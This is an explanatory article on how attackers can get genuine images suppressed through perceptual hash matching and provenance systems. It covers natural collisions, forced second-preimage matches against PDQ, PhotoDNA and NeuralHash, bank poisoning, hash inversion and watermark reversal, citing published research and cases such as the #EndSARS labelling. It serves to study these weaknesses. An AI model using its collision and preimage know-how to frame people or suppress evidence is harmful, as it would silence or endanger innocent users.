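# How attackers get authentic images and video suppressed through hash matching and provenance systems

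## How hash matching and provenance checks decide what stays online

Hash matching identifies a picture or video by a short code that software computes from it. Platforms use these codes to find new copies of files they have already chosen to remove, block or label. Increasingly, they also read provenance data, which travels with a file and records where it came from.

Both methods can fail on genuine material. On 21 October 2020, the day after soldiers shot at #EndSARS protesters in Lagos, Instagram flagged a picture of a bloodied Nigerian flag as "False" less than a minute after users in Nigeria posted it. Facebook's systems had matched the picture to an image that fact-checkers had debunked. TechCabal's *How Facebook and Twitter fact-check information in Africa* (2020) pointed out that the fact check dated from 19 October, before the event in the picture.

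According to Facebook's explanation, reproduced in Techdirt's *Removing Nigerian Police Protest Content Due To Confusion With COVID Misinfo Rules* (2021), a fact-checking partner had debunked a doctored image about the SARS virus. Software then "fanned out" from that image to put the same warning on its duplicates. An error linked the doctored image to a different picture, so the software began marking copies of that one too. The warnings eventually reached posts about the Nigerian police's Special Anti-Robbery Squad, also known as SARS. Techpoint Africa's *Why Facebook labelled content from #LekkiMassacre2020 incident ‘false’* lists photographs of protesters holding the flag and of survivors in hospital among the labelled images. Many Nigerians suspected their government, which was calling the reports of killings fake news. By Facebook's account, nobody had attacked the system, but the mechanism,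 which starts with a hash, works the same way whether an accident or an attacker triggers it.

### Exact and approximate hashes

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a code of fixed length. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which identify exact copies, from perceptual hashes, which identify images or videos that are very similar.

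A good cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, behaves as if it were random, so changing one pixel of an image flips about half the bits of its code. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same code, or create a second file that matches the code of a given one. Cryptographic hashes are therefore excellent for proving that a file has not changed, but they are nearly useless for keeping a banned video off a platform, because recompressing the video or trimming a second from it produces a completely new code.

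Perceptual hashes throw away fine detail and keep the rough layout of the picture. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, in *Squint Hard Enough*, a study of how these functions stand up to attack, set out the matching rule formally. Let H be the hash function and let comp measure the distance between two codes. Files A and B match if

comp(H(A), H(B)) ≤ Δ,

where Δ is the match threshold, the largest distance at which the system still treats two images as the same.

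A toy version fits on paper. Lay a four-by-four grid over a photograph, and write 1 for every square brighter than the picture's average and 0 for every darker one. Read row by row, the sixteen squares give a 16-bit hash. Suppose a platform holds the hash of a forbidden photograph, and somebody uploads a slightly cropped copy:

```
Forbidden photograph   1110 1100 0001 0011
Cropped copy           1110 1000 0001 0111
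```

The two codes differ in the sixth and fourteenth places, so their Hamming distance, the number of places where they differ, is 2. With a threshold of 3, the copy matches. An unrelated picture with the code 0010 0111 1010 0110 has a distance of 10 and does not match.

There are 65,536 possible 16-bit codes. If the platform required an identical code, only one of them would match the forbidden photograph. With a threshold of 1, 17 codes match, but the platform misses the cropped copy. With a threshold of 3, it catches the copy, but 697 codes match, about one in 94, and any innocent picture with one of those codes also matches. Real hashes are much longer and real pictures are far from random, so these toy figures don't indicate collision rates in practice. But at any hash length, raising the threshold to catch more altered copies also raises the chance of matching innocent pictures.

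A perceptual hash cannot have cryptographic strength. A cryptographic hash must make it infeasible to find a second file for a given code, but a perceptual hash is meant to match resized and recompressed copies, so such files are easy to make. Because similar pictures must get similar codes, a small change to a picture moves its code a small distance. An attacker can use that distance to tell whether the picture is getting closer to a given target, which is not possible with a cryptographic hash. Prokos and colleagues trace the weakness to the most useful feature of perceptual hashes, their robustness to small modifications. The designers knew this, and in the specifications of the few widely used functions they warn that they do not claim resistance to an adversary.

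PDQ is one of three functions that recur in the research on attacks. Facebook made it public with *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). It turns a picture into a code of 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. According to documentation on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software packages, the function shrinks the picture, turns it grey, smooths it down to 64 by 64 points, and then breaks it into waves, much as one can break a chord into notes. It keeps the 256 waves with the lowest frequencies, which carry the broad shapes, and records whether the strength of each is above or below the median. At the recommended threshold, two pictures match if their codes differ in no more than 31 bits, or about 12 percent. Two random codes would differ in about half their bits, or 128.

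Microsoft's PhotoDNA is older than PDQ. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* groups it with functions that divide an image into blocks and describe each block in numbers. Its hash is a list of 144 values, each between 0 and 255, rather than a string of bits. Two PhotoDNA hashes are compared by measuring the distance between their lists, and that distance is not comparable to a PDQ distance. Microsoft licenses the function under confidentiality agreements, but outsiders have extracted and analysed what appears to be a working copy.

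Apple's NeuralHash, released in August 2021, takes a third approach. A neural network converts the picture into a list of numbers that reflect its visual content, and a further step reduces these to 96 bits. Apple meant to run it on customers' devices to check photographs bound for its cloud storage against known child sexual abuse material, but later backed away from the plan. Because NeuralHash is mostly an ordinary image-recognition network, it shares the well-studied weaknesses of such networks. Prokos and colleagues found PDQ and PhotoDNA, which contain no neural network, harder to attack.

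### From upload to action

Platforms compare a file's hash with a list of known hashes, called a hash bank. The oldest hash banks cover child sexual abuse images. *SoK*, a survey of content moderation by Scheffler and Mayer (2023), traces them to the early 2000s, when the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) began collecting hashes of known abuse images, an effort that sped up in 2008 after the centre adopted PhotoDNA. Companies have since applied the method to terrorist material, and they share those hashes through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, so that when one company removes a video, the others can remove it too. Researchers and platforms have also proposed or used hash matching against misinformation. In May 2026 the British regulator's *Statement* (Ofcom, 2026) recommended that certain services also use it to detect intimate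 images shared without consent.

Sharing hashes avoids the need to store or exchange the illegal files themselves. But a company that receives only a hash cannot see the image it came from, and the organizations that maintain the lists keep them secret so that offenders cannot test files against them. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking what a list contains.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) gives the fullest public description of how a bank works. It is a ruling by the body that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up to review its moderation decisions. Each of Meta's Media Matching Service banks serves a particular policy or part of a policy. Human reviewers decide which images are eligible. The bank in this case held material from criminal organisations, and two reviewers had to agree before an image was added. The system converts each chosen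 image to a hash. When a user uploads a picture, the system hashes that too and compares it with the hashes in the bank. If it finds a match, it takes the action Meta has set for that bank, such as deleting the post or putting a warning screen over it. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* explains that the company also has banks of permitted images, to keep its systems from removing them.

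A platform can check posts against a bank at upload, or it can search existing posts for matches. The second method explains the timing of the Colombian case. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a user posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which officers beat a man on the ground. Meta removed it sixteen months later because a reviewer had added it to the bank by mistake. Other users lost posts of the same cartoon, and 210 of the 215 who appealed won. Meta's engineers were alerted to the successful appeals around the time of the removal, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case, so the removals could continue. The Board learned how many posts had been removed in total because of the bank, but Meta barred it from publishing the number.

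The hash correctly matched the cartoon to the same cartoon in the database. A single bad entry was enough to cause the wrongful removal, and no improvement to PDQ or PhotoDNA would have prevented it. When a platform answers complaints about wrongful removal by citing the accuracy of its matching, it does not address this kind of error.

The consequences of a match for the person who posted the file vary widely. A "false" label leaves the post up but limits who sees it. When genuine videos of Hong Kong police storming a metro station were mistakenly given a fact-checker's label, Facebook told the Hong Kong Free Press (HKFP, 2020) that it filters such posts out of Instagram's Explore page and hashtag listings. Two users told the newspaper that nobody had informed them when the company reversed the label. Other matches lead to removal, and repeated removals can bring strikes, which limit what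 an account may do. Matches with child abuse material have the most serious consequences. Prokos and colleagues note that US providers report these to a tip line run by NCMEC, which passes cases to the police, and that providers often ban the reported account even when the police conclude that the match was false.

The usual safeguard is a person who looks at the picture before anything serious happens. A forced match between a harmless image and a forbidden one would fool the software but few people, and Prokos and colleagues treat this check as the main reason collisions have done limited damage on platforms that can see what their users upload. However, some removals happen without it. In *Alshifa Hospital* (2024), a case from the war in Gaza, the Oversight Board found that once Meta's specialist teams had judged a video to break certain rules, Meta used its banks to remove matching videos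 automatically, which raised the risk of account restrictions for people whose posts broke no rule. Software may also do the reviewing. Wallace (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. Meta says the models make 13 percent fewer errors than people, but this overall figure does not measure how well they handle pictures prepared to deceive them.

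Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* leaves room for judgment about what share of matches people should examine, tying it to how confident the provider is in its detections. That confidence depends partly on whether the matcher is tuned to miss as little as possible and whether the bank contains unverified hashes.

### Manifests and watermarks

Hash matching works only for files that resemble something already judged, so it can't be used to assess a new photograph from a new protest. For files like that, platforms have started to rely on provenance. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft helped to found. The standard centers on the manifest, a signed record attached to the file that describes how it was made and edited.

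A camera, editing program or AI generator that follows a provenance standard records what it did to the file, such as capturing, cropping or generating the picture. It adds a cryptographic hash of the content and signs the record, called a manifest, with a secret key. Anyone who receives the file can check the signature against the signer's certificate and compute the hash again. If the record or the picture has changed since the signing, the check fails. Cryptographic hashes are useless for catching re-saved copies because any change to the content changes the hash, but the same sensitivity makes them suitable for manifests. Older metadata, such as the Exif data that most cameras write, has no such protection, and anyone can edit it.

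A valid manifest establishes that a particular signer made particular statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true or that the scene was what it seemed. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) say in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of the whole field, that valid provenance does not prove the content true, and that viewers should trust it only as far as they trust the signer. For example, a photograph of a staged arrest taken with a signing camera would still have a valid manifest.

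Cameras are also a weak point. Several recent models from Nikon, Leica and Canon can sign their pictures, as can Google's Pixel 10. But a handheld device is easier to tamper with than a server in a guarded data centre, and Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device cannot supply high-confidence provenance unless its hardware contains a secure enclave, an isolated area that holds the keys and does the signing. Newer versions of the C2PA standard let the certificate reflect how secure the device was, so pictures from an eyewitness's cheap phone would be rated poorly.

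A missing manifest is not evidence for or against a file's authenticity. Most genuine photographs never had one, and software often strips metadata by accident as files move between services. Young and colleagues worry that the public will nonetheless find authentic pictures without provenance less credible as signed ones become more common.

Watermarks survive some of this handling because they sit in the picture itself. An encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder finds the pattern later, even after compression or cropping. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest documented system, Google's, which by then had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A watermark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that may identify, for example, the model that made the picture.

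Like a hash comparison, a watermark reading depends on a threshold. The decoder estimates how likely it is that the pattern is present, and the operator decides how high that estimate must be to count as a detection. In their benchmark, Gowal and colleagues set every system to raise a false alarm on 0.1 percent of unmarked images. They used this rate to compare methods, and the rate in actual use may differ. At 0.1 percent, a million genuine photographs would produce about a thousand false detections without any attack.

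A positive watermark reading is good evidence that a file has passed through a particular company's encoder, but the watermark could be forged. Gowal and colleagues count forgery among the threats they design against, call perfect security impossible, and aim to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive. A positive reading alone also doesn't show how much of the picture the AI made, which matters when someone has touched up a real photograph with an AI tool. A negative reading means little, since many generators add no watermark and a skilled person can remove one.

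If a watermark holds an identifier, a platform can use it to look up a manifest that has gone missing from the file. Young and colleagues consider this pairing of watermark and manifest the most promising route to reliable results. They consider perceptual hashes unfit for high-confidence validation, and they want a person to review potential matches because of collisions and attacks. They are writing about proving where a file came from, which is harder than recognizing a known file, but removal systems at Meta and elsewhere also act on perceptual hash matches.

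So far, provenance signals mostly lead to labels. From January 2027, according to Young and colleagues, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data in posts and show users whether it marks the content as AI-generated or as captured by a camera. Young and colleagues fear that the Act's wording will also oblige platforms to pass on insecure metadata, which anyone could have altered.

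### Evasion and suppression

People attack these systems either to get forbidden material through or to block other people's legitimate material. To evade detection, someone alters a forbidden file until its hash falls outside the matching threshold, or removes the watermark that would identify it. Prokos and colleagues describe how suppression could work using two images with colliding hashes, one illegal and the other from a political campaign. A person who shares the campaign image in good faith then triggers a match.

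The distinction between evasion and suppression matters for defence because measures against one often make the other easier. A platform trying to stop evasion will loosen its matching threshold, add hashes to its banks more quickly and act on matches sooner, and each of these steps helps attackers suppress authentic material. In the toy example, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 caught the cropped copy but also multiplied the number of forbidden codes by 41.

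Suppression can also succeed in less time than evasion, which usually requires material to stay up. Suppressing authentic images for a few critical hours may be enough. Facebook withdrew its labels from the Lagos pictures within about a day and apologised, but during that day Nigerians were trying to show the world what had happened while the army was denying it.

Suppression is the subject of what follows. It has five routes:

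1. Someone alters a picture so that its hash matches that of a forbidden image, and the match then falls on whoever shares the altered picture.
2. In bank poisoning, the attacker gets an entry into a hash bank that causes legitimate images to match.
3. A near-duplicate fake, a doctored copy that closely resembles the genuine recording, draws a verdict that discredits the original or pulls it down as well.
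4. A false claimant asserts ownership of authentic reporting and uses a platform's copyright procedures against the people who published it.
5. By tampering with manifests or watermarks, an attacker makes a real photograph read as AI-generated, one form of what Microsoft's researchers call a reversal attack.

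## When unrelated images match by chance

Two unaltered pictures that look different to a person can have matching hashes by chance, without any attacker. This is called a natural collision. Apple, the European Commission and one of PhotoDNA's designers have all published very low figures for how often this happens. A platform that believes these figures has little reason to check a match before acting on it, so it matters where the figures come from and what they measure.

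Suppose a hash has n bits and every code is equally likely. Two unrelated pictures then share a code with probability 1/2^n. But a collection of N pictures contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a collision becomes likely once the number of pairs approaches 2^n, which happens when N is about 2^(n/2). Mathematicians call this the birthday paradox, because a room of only 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday. With the 16-bit toy hash, a few hundred random pictures would usually be enough for a collision. A 96-bit hash with equally likely codes should need about 2^48 pictures, or some 280 trillion.

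NeuralHash produces chance matches among far fewer pictures than a uniform 96-bit hash would. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) describes a search, made within weeks of the function's release, through the 1.43 million pictures of ImageNet, a public research collection. Most of the identical hashes belonged to versions of the same picture, as they should, but a picture of a nail shared its hash with one of a ski, and a picture of a hatchet shared its hash with one of a nematode worm. ImageNet contains about a trillion pairs of pictures, so a uniform 96-bit hash would have had practically no chance of producing even one such match.

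### Collisions among faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported a more systematic test in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. They tested the functions as black boxes, without using any knowledge of how they work inside, on 202,599 celebrity portraits from the CelebA collection and the same number of pictures without people from the PASS collection. They also blurred the portraits to various degrees, since abuse images often have blurred faces. They inspected the matching pairs by eye, and when they could not decide whether two pictures were really different, they did not count the match against the functions.

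For NeuralHash, the researchers counted only identical codes. For PhotoDNA, they counted near-collisions, pairs whose distance falls below a threshold, because its code is so long that only copies of the same picture are likely to share it exactly. Microsoft has published neither the distance measure nor the threshold it uses, so the researchers used Euclidean distance and thresholds of 150 and 175, all taken from earlier studies.

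| Test | False matches | Hashes computed before the first | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, no people | 0 | none found | not calculated |
| NeuralHash, faces | 12 | 2^16.1, about 70,000 | 30.7 bits |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred faces | 270 | 2^11.6, about 3,100 | 26.0 bits |
| PhotoDNA, faces, threshold 150 | 1 | 2^17, about 131,000 | 34.2 bits |
| PhotoDNA, faces, threshold 175 | 32 | 2^14.6, about 25,000 | 29.2 bits |

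The first NeuralHash collision among unblurred faces took about four billion times fewer images than the birthday estimate for a 96-bit hash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their NeuralHash pairs as the first exact natural collisions, although the ImageNet pairs were found five years earlier.

The researchers notified Apple and Microsoft. They say Apple reproduced all of the results, acknowledged the issues and was investigating solutions. They report only "constructive discussions" with Microsoft, but state that their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

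### Why similar pictures use up fewer codes

The birthday estimate assumes that each bit of the hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is independent of the others. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel checked both assumptions for NeuralHash on several kinds of pictures, using 30,000 of each. For pictures without people, each of the 96 bits was 1 between 35 and 65 percent of the time. For unblurred faces, 30 bits fell outside that range, and for heavily blurred faces, 61 did.

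If bit i is 1 with probability pᵢ, and the bits are independent, two pictures share a whole code with probability

∏ (pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²).

A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 multiplies the chance of a match by 0.5. A bit that is 1 in 80 percent of pictures multiplies it by 0.68, because two pictures will usually agree on that bit whatever they show. For unblurred faces, these uneven bits reduce the expected number of evaluations from 2^48 to 2^43.5, which is still about 12 trillion.

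Most of the remaining gap comes from correlated bits. A bit that always matches another adds no information to the code. Two independent bits should agree about half the time. For pictures without people, nearly all pairs of bits agreed between 40 and 60 percent of the time, but for unblurred faces, 14 percent of pairs fell outside that range. Portraits share a layout, with a face in the middle, hair above it and shoulders below. The bits that respond to this layout help distinguish a portrait from a landscape but do little to distinguish one portrait from another.

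PhotoDNA also leaves much of its range unused, even on varied photographs. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) hashed 160,000 everyday pictures. The hashes' 144 values averaged about 64 on a scale from 0 to 255 and tended to be higher for the middle of the picture than for the edges.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expressed the loss as a single number by calculating how long an ideal hash would be if it collided as often as the real one. This effective length, in the last column of the table, is about 31 bits for NeuralHash on faces, close to the 32 bits in their earlier preprint (2024). For PhotoDNA, whose hash is nominally 1,152 bits long, it is 29 or 34 bits, depending on the threshold.

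The effective length depends on the pictures as well as the function. By the same calculation, the two ImageNet collisions correspond to an effective length of about 39 bits. At that rate, a set of 200,000 pictures would contain 0.04 collisions on average, so finding none among the pictures without people is expected and does not show that such pictures are safe from chance matches.

Some hash functions spread pictures across the possible codes much better than others. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 random others. With a colour-based hash, each of three codes was shared by more than 20,000 photographs, while no NeuralHash or PDQ code was shared by more than five. The number of bits that differed between two PDQ codes clustered tightly around half, as it would for random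 codes. This is reassuring about typical pictures, but roughly 50 million random comparisons were too few to measure chance matches that happen once in a billion. McKeown and Buchanan did not test PhotoDNA because Microsoft restricts access to it.

### One in a trillion and one in 50 billion

Apple (2021) put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion, a figure it elsewhere gave as a yearly rate. It had compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's hashes and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate about thirty times worse, one in a million. It also planned to require about 30 matches before anyone at the company could see an account's flagged pictures. In a library of a million photographs, the assumed rate would produce one false match on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 false matches is far below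 one in a trillion.

The independence of false matches is doubtful, because people take many photographs of the same thing. Steinebach found that PhotoDNA gives similar hashes to pictures from one series, such as several shots of the same giraffes. If NeuralHash does the same, a parent with one false match could easily have a dozen from the same afternoon. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* raised the related objection that outsiders know nothing about Apple's 100 million test photographs and that NeuralHash may not treat all images alike. The results on faces bear this out, but they do not refute the one-in-a-trillion figure, which depends on the 30-match rule as well as the hash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that such safeguards can greatly reduce the number of people wrongly flagged.

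The error rate cited for PhotoDNA began as a design requirement. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel recount that in 2008 Microsoft, NCMEC and the computer scientist Hany Farid specified that any new technology must misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that PhotoDNA had an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion", but he did not explain how the figure was derived. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023), as quoted by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, later described the figure as an estimate "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace it to Farid's testimony and know of no independent evaluation that confirms it. Microsoft may have unpublished test results.

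Steinebach cites an even bolder claim, attributed to NCMEC, of less than one false positive in a trillion, but suspects that the figure combines measurements with mathematical assumptions.

It is also unclear whether "one in 50 billion" is a rate per uploaded image or per comparison. The 2008 requirement was about misclassifying an image, and in the testimony Farid compared the figure with the error rate of a program that classifies single pictures. Both suggest a rate per uploaded image. But in an interview with Fairbrother (2021) on the *Safeguarding Podcast*, Farid used the same number to describe how well PhotoDNA tells two images apart, which suggests a rate per comparison.

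The difference is enormous. Assume that a platform receives a billion uploads a day, the figure Farid gave for Facebook, and compares each with a bank of a million entries:

```
Rate per comparison   1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000,000 = 20,000 false matches a day
Rate per image        1,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000,000,000             = 0.02 false matches a day
```

The platform would make one mistake every 50 days on the per-image reading and 20,000 a day on the other. Doubling the size of the bank would double the second figure.

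Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA misses its target of one false match in 50 billion by many orders of magnitude. However, their rates measure the share of images that match at least one other image in a large set, and this share grows with the set. The comparison is fair only if the target is also a rate per image. Their portraits form about 20 billion pairs, and one pair matched falsely at a threshold of 150. That rate per comparison is only two and a half times worse than the target, and a single false match can't settle a difference that small. At a threshold of 175, the rate was about one in 600 million comparisons, which misses the target whether it is per image or per comparison.

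### How much depends on the threshold

Steinebach had recommended a PhotoDNA threshold between 150 and 175, after seeing no false matches in that range. In one test of 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, the first false matches appeared at a threshold of 225, for 0.3 percent of the pictures. In another test, Steinebach compared 600 random pictures with the rest of the 160,000. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph. The next closest, at 221, was two shots from the same series.

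The false match that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found at a distance of 144 is compatible with Steinebach's results, although they present it as a contradiction. Steinebach's larger test made about 96 million comparisons. At the rate measured on portraits with a threshold of 175, a test of that size would produce a false match only about one time in seven. Steinebach called the experiments minimal compared with practical use and warned that a service checking billions of images might need a lower threshold.

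A lower threshold means missing more copies. On CelebA, PhotoDNA missed 24 percent of matches at a threshold of 150 and 18 percent at 175. Steinebach, by contrast, found that it recognised about 99 percent of compressed or resized copies in that range. Part of the difference is that the CelebA test counts portraits with different filters and very close poses as duplicates, and these are harder to match than recompressed files. Steinebach also found that PhotoDNA performs poorly on cropped images, and that making it robust to larger crops requires a threshold so high that many false positives are inevitable.

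### From test sets to real banks

For a bank of a million entries, the effective lengths imply that PhotoDNA would falsely match 0.005 percent of uploads at a threshold of 150 and 0.16 percent at 175. With a billion uploads a day, that is about 50,000 false matches a day at the lower threshold and 1.6 million at the higher one. These figures are based on the assumption that every upload and every entry resembles a picture in CelebA, a collection of mostly frontal portraits of celebrities, more than 70 percent of them white. Real uploads include meals, receipts and landscapes, and a bank of terrorist videos or debunked memes contains a different mix of images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold abuse material to help them test on it, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper.

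The error rates that Google and Meta report don't give the chance that an innocent upload will match. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), human reviewers at Google rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching had flagged in 2024, or 0.54 percent. Meta reported 0.12 percent, which is the share of the items it acted on that it later restored after appeals. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider Meta's rate consistent with their estimates, but the similarity means little because Meta divides by the items it acted on, while they divide by all the images in a set. Microsoft, which processed 9.6 billion items in 2024, told the Commission that it had too little data to calculate an error rate.

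Chance matches are also hard to use against a particular photograph, because it has to match an entry already in a bank, whereas the birthday estimate counts matches between any two pictures in a collection. With an effective length of 31 bits, some pair among 70,000 portraits is likely to collide, but finding a chance match for one given portrait would take about two billion images. Deliberately altering a picture to produce a match is much quicker.

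## Images altered to match a chosen hash

In a second-preimage attack, someone deliberately alters a picture until its hash matches that of a specific other image. The altered picture looks much the same to a person, but a platform's software treats it as a copy of the other image.

In the notation of the matching rule, the attacker starts with a harmless picture S and a code D, the hash of a forbidden image. The goal is a picture S′ that still looks like S and satisfies

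comp(H(S′), D) ≤ Δ.

Prokos and colleagues point out that the attacker needs only the code D and never has to see the forbidden image, so a leaked hash bank would supply targets even though it contains no pictures. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, doubt that keeping the banks secret is enough, because anyone with a large collection of forbidden images can hash them and expect some of the hashes to be in the bank.

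Copies of the original photograph keep their old hash, and only copies of the altered version match the chosen one. To suppress a protest picture this way, an attacker has to get people to share the altered version. Struppek and colleagues imagine a government that spreads altered images among its critics or among supporters of LGBTQ+ rights, so that the matches reveal who has them. Prokos and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which the attacker alters a forbidden-looking image to match an authentic photograph's hash and gets the altered image onto a blocklist.

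### Collisions, evasion and reconstruction

Finding any two images with the same hash is much easier than making an image match a chosen hash. For an ideal 96-bit hash, matching a given code would take about 2^96 attempts, or 280 trillion times the birthday estimate for finding a collision. But an attacker can't use a colliding pair to suppress an image until one of the two is in a hash bank.

Evading a match is also easier than forcing one, because the hash can change in almost any direction. Struppek and colleagues measured both on NeuralHash. They needed about five rounds of small edits on average to change at least one bit of a picture's hash, which is enough to evade a system that requires identical hashes. Matching a chosen hash took an average of 1,190 rounds.

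Reconstruction attacks try to recover a picture from its hash. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on just 1,000 celebrity portraits and their hashes, using a graphics card from 2015. After about 86 hours of training, the generator could turn the hash of a portrait it had not seen into a face with roughly the right hair and shape. They argue that hashes of intimate pictures need almost as much protection as the pictures themselves.

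Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, see a smaller risk of images being reconstructed from their hashes. They had some success with PhotoDNA hashes of portraits but could not recognise the original people in the results, and they recovered nothing meaningful from more varied pictures. Either way, reconstruction threatens the privacy of people whose images are in a bank, and an attacker who wants to force a match does not need it.

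### Why tolerance makes a hash easy to steer

In the toy example, the unrelated picture was at a distance of 10 from the forbidden photograph, so seven of its bits must change before it matches at a threshold of 3. Slightly brightening a square that is just below the average brightness flips its bit and hardly affects the others. In real functions, too, small edits tend to change the hash only slightly, which is why Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, consider image hashes particularly vulnerable to second preimages. A picture also has far more values to adjust than its hash has bits. NeuralHash reduces 388,800 colour values to 96 bits, so there are an enormous number of ways to reach any given code, including some that people barely notice.

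An attacker with white-box access can calculate how changing each pixel will affect the hash. An attacker with black-box access has to try changes and observe the results, which takes longer. But the black-box attackers in the research run their own copy of the function and see the full hash after every attempt. Someone who can only upload a file to a platform and see whether it stays up gets much less information.

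### The measured results

Soon after Apple released NeuralHash, anonymous researchers showed that they could alter images to match a chosen hash. Struppek and colleagues followed with a large systematic test, and Prokos and colleagues attacked PhotoDNA and PDQ. *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) then used a single method against NeuralHash, PhotoDNA, PDQ and pHash, an older open-source function. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) reported much faster attacks on PhotoDNA. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues, July 2026) used a language model to improve the attack programs.

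| Study | Hash | Access | Forced matches | Computing cost | Visible damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | White-box | 91% of 10,000 pictures | 1,190 rounds of edits on average | Usually slight, with some patches of colour |
| Prokos and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Black-box | 57% to 90% of 30 | About 4 hours each, with one graphics card | Slight |
| Prokos and colleagues | PDQ | Black-box | All 30 | About 3 hours for the whole set, on a 72-core machine | Severe for close matches |
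| Zhang and colleagues | PhotoDNA | Black-box | 100% | Half an hour each, on a six-core processor | About twice the distortion Prokos and colleagues caused |
| Zhang and colleagues | PDQ | Black-box | All 50 | About 4 minutes each, on a 12-core processor | Similar to Prokos and colleagues |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeuralHash | White-box | 92% to 98% of 50 | 410 to 760 rounds of edits on average | Less than on PDQ or PhotoDNA |
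| Deryck and colleagues | PhotoDNA | White-box | Close or equal to 100% | Seconds or minutes, on a laptop | "Visually appealing", in the researchers' words |
| Krylov and colleagues | All four | Black-box | As many as earlier black-box attacks, or more | Far fewer trial hashes than earlier black-box attacks | Less than earlier black-box attacks |

All the test pictures were ordinary. Researchers use harmless images in place of forbidden ones, which doesn't change the mathematics because the hash functions process both in the same way.

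### NeuralHash

Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash's complete neural network from a Mac. They hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs as a substitute for the secret bank of hashes, then altered 10,000 other pictures to try to match those hashes. In one example, an altered photograph of a protest march has exactly the same hash as an unrelated image.

The researchers measured the damage to the pictures using a standard structural similarity score, on which identical pictures score 1. The altered pictures averaged 0.96. Most had some patches of colour, which were occasionally conspicuous. The researchers stopped as soon as the hashes matched, and they expect that further adjustment would improve the pictures.

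For each picture, the researchers targeted the dog photograph with the closest hash, which made success easier. If NeuralHash codes were evenly spread, the closest of 20,580 would differ from the picture's own code in slightly fewer than 30 of the 96 bits, compared with 48 for a random target. The 91 percent success rate therefore does not apply to arbitrary targets. This matters little for suppression when an attacker knows many hashes in a bank and can choose the nearest, but an attacker who knows only one or two has a harder task.

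Compression can also break an exact match. When Struppek and colleagues moderately compressed ordinary pictures, about two of the 96 hash bits changed. They note that most online services and messaging apps compress what users send. A system that tolerates a few differing bits would still register the match.

### The leak of PhotoDNA

Microsoft and NCMEC kept the design of PhotoDNA secret for more than a decade. According to Prokos and colleagues, somebody extracted a working copy from forensic software in 2020, and it was public by 2021. In September 2021 Neal Krawetz published what appears to be a description of the function. By this account, PhotoDNA shrinks a picture to 26 by 26 pixels, removes the colour and divides it into 36 overlapping blocks. For each block it adds up the changes in brightness in four directions, which gives the 144 values of the hash.

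Prokos and colleagues used the extracted copy of PhotoDNA without examining how it worked. They concluded that it was probably genuine, partly because its behavior matched a description published by one of its designers. They disclosed their results to Microsoft and Facebook and did not release their attack code.

The attack's success rate on PhotoDNA is uncertain. The researchers say that 17 of 30 attempts reached the matching threshold, but their comparison of several variants of the attack gives between 25 and 27 of 30. The attack damaged the pictures only slightly, even when it continued well past the threshold.

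The researchers also tried to create matches without using the real hash functions. They trained a neural network to imitate each function and altered images to fool the imitation, but none of those images matched the chosen hash under the real function. This suggests that PhotoDNA's secrecy offered some protection until the leak, since an attacker could not simply build a substitute.

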